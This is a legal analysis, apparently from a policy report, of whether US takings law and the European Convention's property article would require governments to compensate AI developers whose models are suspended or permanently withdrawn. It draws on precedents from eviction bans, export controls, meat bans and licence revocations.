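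The lawyers are calculating each owner's loss from its records of unpaid rent, according to Multifamily Dive. They disagree about how long the taking lasted, because court backlogs made some landlords wait another six months for a hearing after the ban ended. A developer could face a similar dispute over losses from customers who stayed away after its model returned.

### How *Darby* would apply to a halted developer

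*Darby* would help a developer more in showing that the government's action was authorized than in showing that it was a taking. The landlords in that case had to let other people stay on their property, whereas a developer that switches off its model can keep everyone out. Courts disagree even about landlords. The Ninth Circuit ruled that an eviction ban was not a physical taking, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won't Be Taking on This Takings Case*. In August 2026, a federal judge in Seattle dismissed another landlord suit for a similar reason, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*.

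The June directive would probably count as authorized under the *Darby* test. Controlling exports is the Commerce Department's job, and its officials could plausibly believe that the law covered remote access to a model. The House's vote in January to extend export law to remote access suggests that the existing power was doubtful, but that doubt does not amount to an explicit prohibition. The government would have a stronger argument that the directive was unauthorized if Congress had considered such a power and rejected it. In *NBH Land Co. v. United States* (1978), the owner of land near a military base had no takings claim partly because Congress had twice refused to approve the base's expansion.

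Proving that a halt order was retaliatory could weaken a developer's compensation claim. Anthropic persuaded a judge that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation. If a developer proved the same about a halt order, the government could argue that the official had not been carrying out a statute in good faith, so the order was unauthorised even under *Darby*. No court has decided whether that argument would succeed.

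Export control law makes the choice harder because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A developer can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or lies wholly outside the agency's powers. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that the second argument rarely succeeds and requires showing that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute.

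A developer that met this standard would get the order set aside, but the same proof would defeat a takings claim under *Darby*. A developer that failed to meet it would lose its challenge to the order but could still seek compensation. This tradeoff is an inference from the two decisions, and a developer could avoid it by winning on constitutional grounds instead. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't mention the Tucker Act, so it probably doesn't affect compensation claims. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to find that Congress had withdrawn the Tucker Act remedy when Congress had not clearly said so.

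Owners sometimes try to avoid the authority requirement by alleging an "illegal exaction", meaning that the government unlawfully took their money. The judge in *Modern Sportsman* rejected this argument from bump stock owners because they had lost devices and had paid nothing to the government. A halted developer would have the same difficulty, since it loses income it would have received from customers.

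Detailed conditions in an AI law could also affect which developers are compensated. Suppose a statute allowed halts only after a declared emergency, and an official halted a model without one. A court might treat the condition as an explicit limit on the official's authority and deny compensation. The developer would then depend on getting the order set aside quickly.

### Who caused the loss?

The owner must show that the government caused its loss. This is difficult when an order covers only some users but the developer cuts off all of them, as Anthropic did. The closest precedent may be *A & D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014). During the financial crisis, the government rescued General Motors and Chrysler, allegedly on condition that they end their contracts with many car dealers. The Federal Circuit accepted that the government could be responsible for the carmakers' actions if it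 had coerced them. But the dealers also had to show that their contracts would have been worth something if the government had let the carmakers fail.

A developer could argue that a 90-minute deadline coerced it in the same way, because it couldn't check its users' nationality in time. That argument would weaken as the weeks passed. If Order A covered only foreign users, who provide 40% of the model's income, and the developer could have built a reliable identity check within 30 days, it could blame the order for all $240 million of its lost foreign income. It could blame the order for only the first $120 million of the $360 million it lost at home, because the rest would result from its own decision to keep the model off.

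Customers and cloud hosts would find it harder to claim compensation. A company like Legion may have enough at stake to ask a court to cancel an order, but to claim compensation it must show that the government took something it owned. *Omnia*, the case about the steel buyer, would normally defeat that claim, because the order only frustrated the company's contract. The same applies to a cloud host whose machines are idle because a developer has withdrawn a model.

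The result might differ if the government aimed its order at the host. In the car dealers' case, the Federal Circuit distinguished *Omnia* because the dealers alleged that the purpose of the government's conditions was to end their contracts. An order telling a cloud company to terminate its contract with a particular developer would be much more like that case. The host would still have to prove that it had lost something of value, which could be hard if it can rent the machines to another customer.

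Shareholders usually can't claim for a fall in the value of their shares. In *Starr International v. United States* (2017), a large shareholder in the insurer AIG sued over the 80% stake the government demanded in return for a rescue loan. The Federal Circuit held that the claim belonged to AIG. The trial judge had ruled that the government acted unlawfully but awarded nothing, because without the loan the shares would have been worthless. If a government halted a model just before the model caused a disaster, it could similarly argue that a lawsuit or a loss of public trust might soon have destroyed the model's value anyway.

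Foreign owners can also claim, with some restrictions. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the takings clause protected a Russian company whose shipbuilding contracts the government had requisitioned. But a foreigner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims only if Americans can sue that person's government in its own courts. The rule dates from 1868, as the Federal Circuit recounted in *Ferreiro v. United States*. A foreign group could probably avoid this restriction if an American subsidiary owned the weights. The Court of Federal Claims also can't hear claims that depend on a treaty (U.S. Code, *Treaty cases*), so a foreign investor would have to pursue any rights under an investment treaty elsewhere.

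### What was the model worth?

If the developer proves a taking, the court normally awards the property's fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time. Compensation depends on what the owner lost, so a developer couldn't, for example, claim extra because its model was unusually valuable to the military.

The measure leaves out much of what a halt costs the developer. Idle chips, customer refunds, damage to its reputation and delays to its next model are mostly consequential losses, which owners bear themselves, as the canner in *Mitchell* did.

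Nobody trades the weights of leading models on an open market, so experts would have to estimate the price. They might forecast the model's income, or work out the model's share of the company's value from what investors had recently paid for stock. Under Order B, the developer's experts would claim the full loss of $7 billion.

The government would object that no sensible buyer would have paid $10 billion for a model that might be too dangerous to sell. Suppose buyers had seen a 40% chance that the government would lawfully withdraw the model without paying, leaving reusable technology worth $3 billion. They would have offered $7.2 billion (0.6 × $10 billion + 0.4 × $3 billion). After subtracting the $3 billion of technology that the developer kept, the award would be $4.2 billion. Each further ten percentage points of risk would reduce the award by $700 million.

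| How the court values the loss | Award under Order B |
|---|---|
| It ignores the danger | $7 billion |
| Buyers saw a 40% chance of lawful withdrawal | $4.2 billion |
| Buyers considered lawful withdrawal certain | Nothing |

The developer's best answer is that compensation must exclude changes in value caused by the government's own project. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), which concerned a tugboat requisitioned during the war, the Supreme Court excluded any increase in the boat's value that came from the government's urgent need for tugs. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power* (1961), the Court applied the rule in owners' favor, saying that judges must ignore a fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking. If a developer's share price fell because newspapers reported that officials were about to halt its model, that fall shouldn't reduce the award.

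A court would therefore have to separate any loss in the model's value caused by fear of this order from any loss caused by the model's own risks. A buyer who knew that the safeguards were easy to bypass would have paid less, whatever officials were planning. Courts valuing land similarly consider how likely the owner was to get permission to build. The danger may help the government argue that there was no taking, and it could still reduce the compensation if that argument fails.

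The legal measure is what the model is worth, not the $2 billion the developer spent building it. An owner may claim $10 billion for a model worth that much but nothing for a worthless one, even if each took $2 billion to build. Building costs could still matter if the court found income forecasts too speculative. The government would then point out that a buyer could train an equivalent model for less than $2 billion, because training methods improve quickly.

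The government would owe interest on any award, because the Constitution requires it to leave the owner as well off as if it had paid on time. If a case over Order B lasted six years and the court allowed simple interest at 4% a year, a $4.2 billion award would grow by about $1 billion.

### The price of a temporary halt

A developer under Order A would probably lose. If a court did find a taking, it would have to calculate compensation differently, because the developer gets its model back. Courts usually start with *Kimball Laundry*, in which the Supreme Court held that the owner should receive the rent a tenant would have paid while the Army ran the laundry, plus compensation for lost customers.

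On that approach, the court would ask what another company would have paid to run the model for 90 days. That company would have paid less than the $600 million the model earned, because it would expect a profit. If it wanted a profit of $100 million, the rent would be $500 million. The developer would have difficulty adding compensation for lost customers, since the government never ran its business.

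*Wheeler v. City of Pleasant Grove* (1987), in which an Alabama city had blocked an apartment project, points to a lower figure. The federal appeals court awarded a market rate of return on the value the restriction had removed, for as long as the restriction lasted. If a three-month suspension made a $10 billion model worthless while it lasted, and investors expected a 12% annual return, the award would be about $300 million. An AI developer would object, as it would to *Tahoe-Sierra*, that a method designed for land undercompensates the owner of a model that quickly loses its value.

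## When does the European Convention require payment?

In a US court, a halted developer receives the market value of what it lost if it proves a taking, and nothing otherwise. European judges have more latitude. Under Article 1 of Protocol No. 1, they ask whether a government interfered with a company's possessions, whether it acted lawfully and in the general interest, and whether it struck a fair balance between the public and the owner. Compensation matters mainly to the last question, and how much it matters depends on the kind of interference.

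The *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), a non-binding document by the staff of the European Court of Human Rights, covers decisions on land, trade marks, fishing permits and bank shares. A halted developer would have to argue from cases like these.

### What counts as a possession

The European Court of Human Rights defines "possessions" independently of national property law. For intangible assets, it looks mainly at whether the owner's legal position has economic value. *ECtHR on Trademark Protection* (2007) describes *Anheuser-Busch v. Portugal* (2007), in which an American brewer had applied in 1981 to register "Budweiser" as a trade mark and a Czech company defeated the application by relying on a 1986 treaty. The court held that even an unfinished application was a possession. Anheuser-Busch still lost, because the Portuguese courts had only settled a dispute between two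 companies and hadn't done so arbitrarily. If an unfinished application counts as a possession, secret model weights worth billions almost certainly do too.

An existing clientele can also count as a possession. In *Van Marle v. the Netherlands* (1986), the judges accepted this for accountants who had built up a clientele by their own work and were refused registration under new professional rules. The accountants still lost, because the judges found a fair balance between their interests and the public interest. A developer could therefore rely on its goodwill more easily than in the United States.

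Future income is a possession only once the owner has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. The $600 million that the hypothetical developer loses under Order A would not qualify. But the developer could argue that the order reduces the value of something it already owns. In *Pannon Plakát v. Hungary* (2022), a law forced advertising companies to remove their roadside hoardings. The companies kept the hoardings and could sell them for parts, but the judges found an interference because the hoardings had lost their value for their main purpose. A developer that can keep its model weights but not sell access to them is in much the same position.

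A licence to run a business is also a possession, whereas American courts have repeatedly refused to treat permits as property. But the company must hold the licence. In *UAB AmberCore DC v. Lithuania* (2023), the government had refused on national security grounds to let two companies build a data centre. The judges found that they had no legitimate expectation of a permit, and so no possession to protect. A developer refused permission to release a model would probably fail for the same reason, but one that lost an existing licence would at least pass this first stage.

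### Deprivation and control of use

In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), Stockholm had obtained permits to expropriate two properties and had banned building on them while it decided what to do. One permit lasted 23 years, and the city never expropriated either property. The judges read three rules into the article. The first protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions in general, the second limits when a state may deprive people of them, and the third lets the state control their use. The judges applied the first rule to the permits because the owners kept their buildings but could lose them at any time. Sweden lost because the owners had borne "an individual and excessive burden", which the state could have justified only by letting them seek a shorter permit or claim compensation.

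Owners suffer a deprivation when the law ends their ownership, but they can also suffer one while keeping their title. In *Papamichalopoulos v. Greece* (1993), the navy built a base on private land, and the owners could no longer enter, sell or mortgage it. The European Court of Human Rights usually treats milder restrictions, such as rent controls, frozen bank accounts and the loss of a business licence, as control of use.

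Suspending a model would almost certainly count as control of use. Permanent withdrawal probably would too, because the developer keeps the model's weights and can still learn from them. In response, the developer might cite *Aygun v. Turkey* (2011), where a dam destroyed 40% of the value of some land and all the value of other land. The judges called that a deprivation, and Order B's 70% loss lies between the two figures. But the dam also partly cut the owners off from their land, while the developer still has full access to the weights.

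An order to hand over the only copy of the weights would clearly be a deprivation. If the developer could keep a copy, it would lose only its exclusive control, and the judges might apply the general rule instead.

An order to delete the weights looks like a deprivation because it leaves nothing to own, but the Court has treated the demolition of illegal buildings and the slaughter of infected cattle as control of use. It has been readier to find a deprivation when the owner was blameless, as in *B.K.M. Lojistik v. Slovenia* (2017), where the state permanently confiscated a company's lorry because somebody else had used it to traffic drugs. A developer that had followed every safety rule could rely on that case, but if it had broken the rules, the government would cite the demolition and cattle cases.

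### Was the order lawful and in the general interest?

A developer that shows the order had no proper basis in national law normally wins without the judges weighing the public benefit. Even when a statute authorizes the order, it must be clear enough for a company with good lawyers to foresee what officials might do, and the owner must have a reasonable opportunity to challenge their actions.

The Commerce Department's June letter would have been open to challenge under the Convention if a European ministry had sent it, because its legal basis was doubtful and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. But the judges look at the whole procedure, so they might accept an urgent order if the developer could get a prompt hearing afterwards.

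Governments rarely lose a case for failing to act in the general interest. The European Court of Human Rights accepts a legislature's view of what the general interest is unless that view is "manifestly without reasonable foundation", and preventing cyberattacks would easily count. One of the few exceptions was *Megadat.com v. Moldova* (2008), in which officials could not show that they had followed any genuine and consistent policy when they cancelled an internet provider's licences. A developer halted for a flaw that officials tolerated in its competitors' models could make a similar complaint.

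### Fair balance and the price of property

Judges decide most cases on the fair balance, comparing the burden on the owner with the importance of the government's aim. They have no fixed list of factors, and they leave governments some latitude, called the margin of appreciation. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Business and Human Rights* (2026), this latitude is wider when national security is at stake and when practice varies across Europe. A government that halts a model would probably benefit on both grounds, since European countries have little shared practice on this.

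When a government deprives an owner of property, it must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. It can withhold all payment only in exceptional circumstances. The European Court of Human Rights found such circumstances in *Jahn v. Germany* (2005) because of the unique conditions of German reunification. It found none in *The Holy Monasteries v. Greece* (1994), where a statute transferred monastery land to the state without compensation.

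Payment can be less than market value. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), a law let long-term tenants buy their homes from their landlords for less than full price. The judges accepted this because Parliament was trying to correct a social injustice. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), the former owners of nationalised aircraft and shipbuilding companies complained that the government had paid far too little. They also lost, because the judges gave Parliament wide latitude to decide what to pay when it nationalised a whole industry.

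In *Scordino v. Italy* (2006), by contrast, an Italian family had received about half the market value of a piece of land, and the judges found this too little because the expropriation was not part of any wider reform. A government that took the hypothetical developer's $10 billion model and paid $5 billion would therefore have a much better defence if it was nationalising the whole frontier AI industry than if it had singled out one company.

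When a state controls the use of property, non-payment is a factor but can't make the interference unlawful on its own. In *Depalle v. France* (2010), a man had to demolish a house that stood on publicly owned land by the sea. He received no compensation, although the authorities had tolerated the house for decades. The judges found no violation, because every permit to occupy the land had stated that he could lose it without payment.

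Such warnings have often defeated owners' claims. In *Fredin v. Sweden* (1991), the owner of a gravel pit lost his permit without compensation, under a law that was already in force when he invested. A European government could therefore greatly improve its position by stating in an AI law, before developers train their models, that it may withdraw a dangerous model without paying. The clause would help less with orders against models trained before the law passed.

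### Applying the test to Orders A and B

Order A would probably comply with the Convention without payment. The judges tend to look more favourably on temporary measures, and the loss is only 6% of the model's value. To win, the developer would need to show more than lost income, such as an automatic ban that no court could review, or officials who refused to consider a filter that would have fixed the flaw.

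The government would have more difficulty defending a suspension that it kept extending. In *Zelenchuk and Tsytsyura v. Ukraine* (2018), Ukraine had banned the sale of farmland, promised to lift the ban and then repeatedly extended it without good reason. The owners won, partly because they had spent years not knowing when they could sell. A developer under a 90-day order that officials had renewed six times could make the same argument, and its model would lose value faster than farmland does.

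A court could rule either way on Order B. The developer loses $7 billion and receives nothing, which is a heavy burden for one company. But the lack of compensation would not decide the case by itself, and a serious danger could justify even a very large loss. The developer would have a poor chance of winning if the government had strong evidence, had warned developers in advance and had considered milder measures. It would have a much better chance if officials had approved the model for release and then withdrawn it over a disputed flaw.

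The judges often ask whether the government considered milder measures. In *Pendov v. Bulgaria* (2020), police investigating other people kept a man's server for seven and a half months, although they could have copied the data and returned it. The judges found that this did not strike a fair balance. A government that only wanted to examine a model would likewise find it hard to justify seizing the developer's only copy of the weights.

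A general ban on large training runs would be harder to challenge than either order. A model that doesn't exist yet isn't a possession, so the developer would have to base its claim on its idle chips, half-trained weights or existing customers. The judges also give less weight to the effect on one company when a parliament has carefully debated a general rule and has good reasons for it.

### Emergencies

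Article 15 of the Convention lets a state suspend some of its obligations "in time of war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". This is called derogation. The state may do only what the situation strictly requires, must respect its other duties under international law, and must tell the Council of Europe what it has done and why. States can't derogate from some rights, such as the ban on torture, but they can derogate from the property article. Estonia and Georgia both did so during the COVID-19 pandemic.

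An AI system that was disabling hospitals and power stations might threaten the life of a nation, but a disputed flaw in one model would not. A government could also act before the damage began. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the judges accepted that the terrorist threat after the September 11 attacks was an emergency, although no such attack had yet happened in Britain, and said that a state need not wait for disaster to strike. This rule is more generous to governments than the American necessity defence, which requires an imminent danger. Britain still lost, because it had locked up foreign suspects without trial but not British ones who posed the same threat.

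Derogation would probably add little to the government's defence of a suspension, since a real emergency already weighs heavily in the fair balance test. It could be more useful if officials had to seize chips or delete weights before there was time for a hearing. Even then, the government would have to explain why it couldn't pay the owner after the emergency passed.

### Who can apply, and what they can win

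Companies, including foreign ones, can bring claims under the Convention. An American developer could therefore complain about an order from France or Britain, but not about one from the US government, because the United States is not a party. The property article does not bind Switzerland or Monaco, which have not ratified the protocol that contains it.

Shareholders usually can't claim for harm to their company. In *Agrotexim v. Greece* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim by the majority shareholders of a brewery because the brewery could have brought the claim itself. The Court makes exceptions for companies with a single owner and for companies that can't bring a claim in practice, for instance because the state has taken over their management.

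If the European Commission ordered the halt, the developer would have to sue in the EU's own courts, under the property guarantee in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, because the EU is not a party to the Convention. If a national government was only carrying out an EU order and had no choice, the European Court of Human Rights would start by presuming that EU law protects the developer well enough. It did so in *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), after Ireland impounded a leased Yugoslav aircraft under EU sanctions.

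The developer must take its complaint through the national courts before going to the European Court of Human Rights, and it then has four months from the final national decision to file there. In many countries, national judges can apply the Convention themselves, so a strong claim may succeed in the national courts.

If the European Court of Human Rights finds a violation that national law can't fully repair, Article 41 lets it award "just satisfaction", which usually means money. When a state has taken land unlawfully, the court's method under *Guiso-Gallisay v. Italy* (2009) is to start with the land's market value when the owner lost it, adjust that for inflation, and add simple interest and a sum for lost opportunities.

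A developer that won because it never had a hearing would probably receive much less. The judges would have to consider whether a hearing would have saved the model, and they might decide that nobody can tell. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), a television company won €10 million after holding a national broadcasting licence for nearly ten years before the state gave it any frequencies.

Very large awards are possible but rare. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay the shareholders of the oil company Yukos about €1.9 billion over unfair tax penalties and the way it had collected them. A developer seeking $7 billion would be asking for several times that amount. Russia has not paid, and the court cannot seize a state's assets, but most European governments do pay.

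### The same halt under both systems

| Situation | United States | European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day suspension (Order A) | Probably no taking | Control of use, and probably a fair balance without payment |
| Permanent withdrawal (Order B) | Could be a taking if the court looks at the model alone | Probably control of use, and the fair balance could go either way |
| Handover of the only copy of the weights | Strong claim to market value | Deprivation, so the government must normally pay a sum reasonably related to value |
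| Deletion of the weights | Reasonable claim to a physical taking | Probably deprivation if the developer is blameless |
| Revocation of a licence to sell access | The licence is probably not property | The licence is a possession, but payment isn't automatic |
| Order without a proper legal basis | A court may set it aside, but compensation can become harder to win | Normally a violation, though the award may be small |

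The two systems are most similar on seizure. In both, a government usually has to pay if it takes the weights for itself, but often doesn't if it only stops their use. A European legislature has more freedom to pay less than market value, particularly as part of a broad economic reform.

American courts and the Strasbourg court differ more over Order B. In an American court, the result could depend on which property the judges compare the loss with. The Strasbourg judges don't have to make that choice and would look at the developer's whole situation. They would also pay more attention to how officials reached their decision. A developer with a good complaint about a rushed or arbitrary order might therefore do better in Strasbourg, while one that officials treated fairly but that lost an enormous amount of money might do better in an American court.

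Some American courts treat public safety as a complete defence, whereas the judges in Strasbourg weigh it against the loss, however serious the danger.

The difference is clearest when a government pays for only part of the loss. Suppose a government imposed Order B and repaid the $2 billion the developer had spent building its model. The court in Strasbourg might well find that this payment struck a fair balance. An American court that found a taking and valued the loss at $7 billion would require the government to pay another $5 billion.

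## How have European courts treated firms shut down for public safety?

No European court is known to have decided a property claim by a halted AI developer. But European judges have heard claims from meat processors, a gun dealer, a restaurant and an internet provider that governments had ordered to stop all or part of their business. Most of these businesses lost. In most of the successful cases, officials had also treated the business worse than its competitors, or one owner had borne nearly all of the cost.

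### Bans on harmful products

In March 1996, the British government's scientific advisers reported new findings about BSE, or mad cow disease. The government banned the sale of meat from cattle heads a week later, with one day's notice. Nine small firms that specialised in cutting this meat had to stop work, and six of them ceased trading.

In *Pinnacle Meat Processors Company and 8 Others v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications to the court in Strasbourg, rejected the firms' claim. The firms accepted that the ban had a legitimate purpose but objected to the lack of compensation for their lost livelihood. The government had paid 65% of the pre-crisis value of unsold stock, just over £430,000 in total for six of the firms. It had given farmers, slaughterhouses and renderers much more. The Commission treated the ban as control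 of use, because the firms still owned their premises, vehicles and tools and could sell them or use at least some of them for other meat. It also accepted that the government could reserve further aid for businesses the beef industry couldn't survive without.

The firms' accountants had valued them mainly by their future earnings. Pinnacle had net assets of £128,665, but the accountants valued it at £1.3 million. The Commission distrusted these figures because they assumed a stable market, when fear of BSE must already have depressed it. An AI developer would face the same objection, since most of the hypothetical model's $10 billion value is expected income.

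Britain banned handguns in 1997, after a man shot dead 16 children and their teacher at a Scottish primary school. A wholesaler that had earned 30% of its sales from handguns and related products received £890,000 for its stock, which was the price it had paid for the guns plus 25%. It also wanted compensation for the lost business. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Limited v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights refused, partly because future income is not a possession and the company hadn't separated its future income from its goodwill. Gun laws had also been getting stricter since 1920, so the company had no legitimate expectation of being able to keep selling any particular type of gun.

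In both cases the government paid for goods that the owners could no longer sell, and paid little or nothing for the rest of the business. An AI developer's nearest equivalent to unsold goods is its model weights, which it usually keeps after a halt. Most of its loss is therefore of the kind that these owners had to bear themselves. The developer could still distinguish the gun case by pointing out that AI has no comparable history of tightening controls.

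Tobacco companies lost in the English courts when they challenged the government's ban on logos and brand colours on cigarette packs. In *British American Tobacco v. Secretary of State for Health* (2016), Mr Justice Green held that the companies still owned their trade marks and that the government had only controlled their use. He added that, even if the ban had deprived the companies of their property, the harm done by smoking would have justified paying no compensation. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision later that year. A government that halted an AI model could rely on this reasoning if the model had already done great harm. The reasoning would be much less persuasive if the model's flaw were disputed, because the evidence against tobacco had accumulated over decades.

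A legislature has particular freedom when it bans an activity for everyone. The Hunting Act 2004 banned hunting wild mammals with dogs in England and Wales and provided no compensation, although the High Court expected some people to lose all or part of their livelihood. In *Friend and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights said it would respect a legislature's choice of which losses to compensate unless it was "manifestly arbitrary or unreasonable". Parliament had acted after a public inquiry and long debate, and hunts had continued to meet and follow artificial scents. The ban was about animal suffering and ethics, so a legislature protecting human lives should have at least as much freedom. A minister's sudden order to a single developer would not have the same kind of debate behind it.

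### Suspensions while officials check for harm

The case most like Order A, the 90-day suspension, involved a temporary ban on collecting young mussels in Ireland. In December 2007, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had been allowing shellfish farming in protected bird habitats without properly assessing its effects. The following June, an Irish minister imposed the ban in 24 coastal areas, including Castlemaine harbour in County Kerry. A company that farmed mussels in the harbour had bought a boat for €1 million the month before.

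The harbour reopened on October 5, but by then predators had eaten most of the young mussels. Because mussels take two years to mature, the company had none to sell in 2010. The company put its lost profit at €289,599. In 2011 a full assessment of the harbour found no reason to expect mussel fishing to disturb the environment.

The Irish High Court awarded the company €275,000, but the Supreme Court overturned the award by three votes to two, according to the Irish Examiner's *Mussel firms’ €400k order for damages is overturned*. The company then lost at the European Court of Human Rights in *O'Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development Ltd v. Ireland* (2018). The judges reasoned that a commercial operator should have known since at least the 2007 ruling that an interruption was possible. The company could still harvest mussels it had already laid, and it hadn't proved that its loss was unavoidable.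 Officials had also given the harbour priority and reopened it within four months.

A government that suspended a model while testing it for danger would rely heavily on this decision, even if the tests later showed the model was safe. The decision also makes it harder to recover losses that appear after a suspension ends, such as lost business from customers who have signed long contracts with a competitor. It suggests that a developer takes a risk if it commits money to a new data centre after regulators have publicly raised concerns. The developer's best answer is that Ireland closed 24 areas, whereas an order against one company leaves its competitors in business.

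European businesses closed during the COVID-19 pandemic made similar claims. In *Toromag v. Slovakia* (2023), gym operators complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the state had closed their gyms without compensation. The court rejected the complaint because the companies had not first used the remedies available in Slovakia, so it did not rule on fair balance.

In July 2020, Austria's Constitutional Court considered whether businesses closed during the pandemic had a right to compensation. It applied both the Austrian constitution and the property article of the European Convention on Human Rights, which has constitutional rank in Austria. Parliament had replaced an older right to compensation for closed businesses with a package of grants and wage support. The court accepted that the closures seriously interfered with property, but held that the aid made the burden proportionate.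 Germany's Federal Court of Justice also refused to compensate a hotel and restaurant owner in 2022, mainly on its interpretation of German infection law.

The Austrian ruling is less useful to a government that halts a single developer, because it depended partly on the public aid. A developer halted because of its own model would probably receive no wage support or grants. If it did, a court would likely count them in the government's favour.

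### Orders against a single business

Officials can win in court even when they single out one business. In July 1983, the Swedish authorities withdrew the alcohol licence of Le Cardinal, a restaurant in Helsingborg, with immediate effect. Tax inspectors had found that three years earlier, when the owner ran the restaurant through another company, 93,000 kronor of its 770,000 kronor turnover was not properly accounted for. In January 1983, the county authorities had decided a warning was enough and renewed the licence. In May, a court acquitted the owner of obstructing the tax authorities. A national board then overruled the county, and the restaurant closed.

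In *Tre Traktörer Aktiebolag v. Sweden* (1989), a restaurant company claimed almost 4 million kronor after Sweden revoked its licence to serve alcohol. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the measure was severe and that the authorities could have chosen a milder one. But it found unanimously that Sweden had struck a fair balance, because the country had a long-standing policy of restricting alcohol and the discrepancies in the company's alcohol accounts were large. By six votes to one, it held that Sweden should have let the company challenge the decision in court. It awarded 60,000 kronor for legal costs but no damages, because it couldn't tell what a Swedish court would have decided.

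The restaurant's defeat suggests that earlier official approval may not be enough for a developer to win its claim. The Swedish authorities had renewed the licence six months before they withdrew it, and the judges took this into account but didn't consider it decisive. A government that tested a model and approved its release could similarly argue that it later had good reason to change its mind.

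Moldova's largest internet provider won *Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova* (2008) because officials had treated it far worse than other companies. Megadat had moved its headquarters to another of its offices without updating the address on its licences. In September 2003, the regulator warned 91 telecommunications companies about unpaid fees or outdated addresses and gave them ten days to fix the problem. Megadat complied, but the regulator cancelled its licences anyway, at a meeting it hadn't invited the company to. The 59 companies that had ignored the warning received only three-month suspensions.

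Moldova's courts upheld the cancellation without seriously considering whether it was proportionate, and the appeal court heard the case in Megadat's absence. The state-owned telephone company then disconnected Megadat and offered the firm's customers internet access without a connection charge. The European Court of Human Rights found that officials could not identify any actual harm caused by the old address and that Megadat had borne an excessive burden.

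In *Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova* (2011), the company claimed €12.5 million in lost business, mostly profits it expected from services such as digital television. The court refused to count plans that "never went further than anticipation" and would have needed new licences. It accepted the government's offer of €120,000 in damages, which the company had called unacceptably low, and added €10,000 for costs. The damages were about 1% of the claim, or roughly seven months of the company's 2003 profit. Seven months of earnings from the hypothetical model would be $1.4 billion, compared with the $7 billion the developer loses under Order B, the permanent withdrawal. The court didn't set a seven-month rule, but the case shows that an owner may recover little even when officials have unfairly destroyed its business.

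A Hungarian shopkeeper won for similar reasons in *Vékony v. Hungary* (2015). His family had sold tobacco in its grocery shop since 1994. In 2012 Parliament made tobacco retail a state monopoly and required retailers to bid for the right to sell tobacco. He lost his licence without compensation and failed to obtain a new one. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation and awarded him €15,000 for the lost business and €6,000 for legal costs, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Vekony v. Hungary*. In a later case brought by other Hungarian tobacco sellers, the court explained that the decisive problem had been a tender "on the verge of arbitrariness". Companies that had distributed schoolbooks also won, in *Könyv-Tár Kft and Others v. Hungary* (2018), after the state took over their market.

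In all three disputes, the state or a company it controlled gained from the owner's exclusion. An ordinary halt order produces no such gain, but one could arise if a government stopped a commercial model and then moved the model's customers to a state-backed competitor.

In *R (on the application of Mott) v Environment Agency* (2018), the UK Supreme Court ruled that a fishery leaseholder was owed compensation for catch limits, even though the limits were meant to protect salmon stocks. Mr Mott leased a fishery in the Severn Estuary and caught about 600 salmon in an average year. The Environment Agency limited him to 30 fish in 2012 and to even fewer in the next two years. The Court held that this removed at least 95% of the benefit of his right and came close to a deprivation of property. The agency had made him bear most of the burden of conservation without considering the effect on his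 livelihood, so a fair balance required compensation. Lord Carnwath stressed that the case was exceptional and that people have no general right to compensation when environmental controls reduce the value of their property.

### How an order against one AI developer would compare

| Business | What the order left it | Paid before the ruling | Property claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle-head processors | Premises, vehicles and some useful tools | 65% of the value of unsold stock | Lost |
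| Gun wholesaler | About 70% of its trade | £890,000 | Lost |
| Hunting businesses | Following artificial scents | Nothing | Lost |
| Mussel farm | Harvesting mussels already laid | Nothing | Lost |
| Restaurant | Premises and fittings | Nothing | Lost |
| Internet provider | Assets it could sell | Nothing | Won |
| Tobacco retailer | The rest of the grocery trade | Nothing | Won |
| Salmon fisherman | No more than 5% of his right | Nothing | Won |

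The restaurant and the internet provider were in much the same position after losing their licences, but only the provider won, because it could show that 59 companies had behaved worse and been treated less harshly. A halted developer would need the same kind of evidence. Anthropic's June tests, which found that older models could reproduce the exploit that worried the government, would be a good start. The government would have to explain why it left those models on sale, perhaps by showing that the halted model was better at finding serious flaws or had far more users. If it could not, the developer would have a strong case.

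The judges are less concerned with how much notice an owner had than with whether the owner could respond. The meat processors had one day's notice, the mussel farmers had three days' and the tobacco retailer had about ten months'. The restaurant could submit its arguments to the authorities before it lost its licence, but the internet provider couldn't. A 90-minute deadline might therefore be acceptable if officials heard the developer within days and a court could review their decision soon afterwards. If officials refused to discuss a fix for weeks, the short deadline would look much worse.

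The time an owner needs to adapt also depends on what it should have foreseen. A government would again quote developers' own warnings about dangerous models, just as the judges counted the mussel farmers' knowledge of the 2007 ruling against them. But that ruling was about the farmers' own industry, and general warnings about AI are much less useful for predicting when officials might withdraw a particular model.

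The government would usually have the stronger case on how much the order leaves the owner. Order B leaves the hypothetical developer with $3 billion worth of technology and 86% of its total worth, so the developer's position is closer to the gun wholesaler's than the salmon fisherman's. A start-up whose only product was the halted model would have a better argument, although six of the nine meat processors went out of business and still lost their claims. A small developer therefore has a stronger claim than a large one for the same kind of order, even if the large one loses more money.

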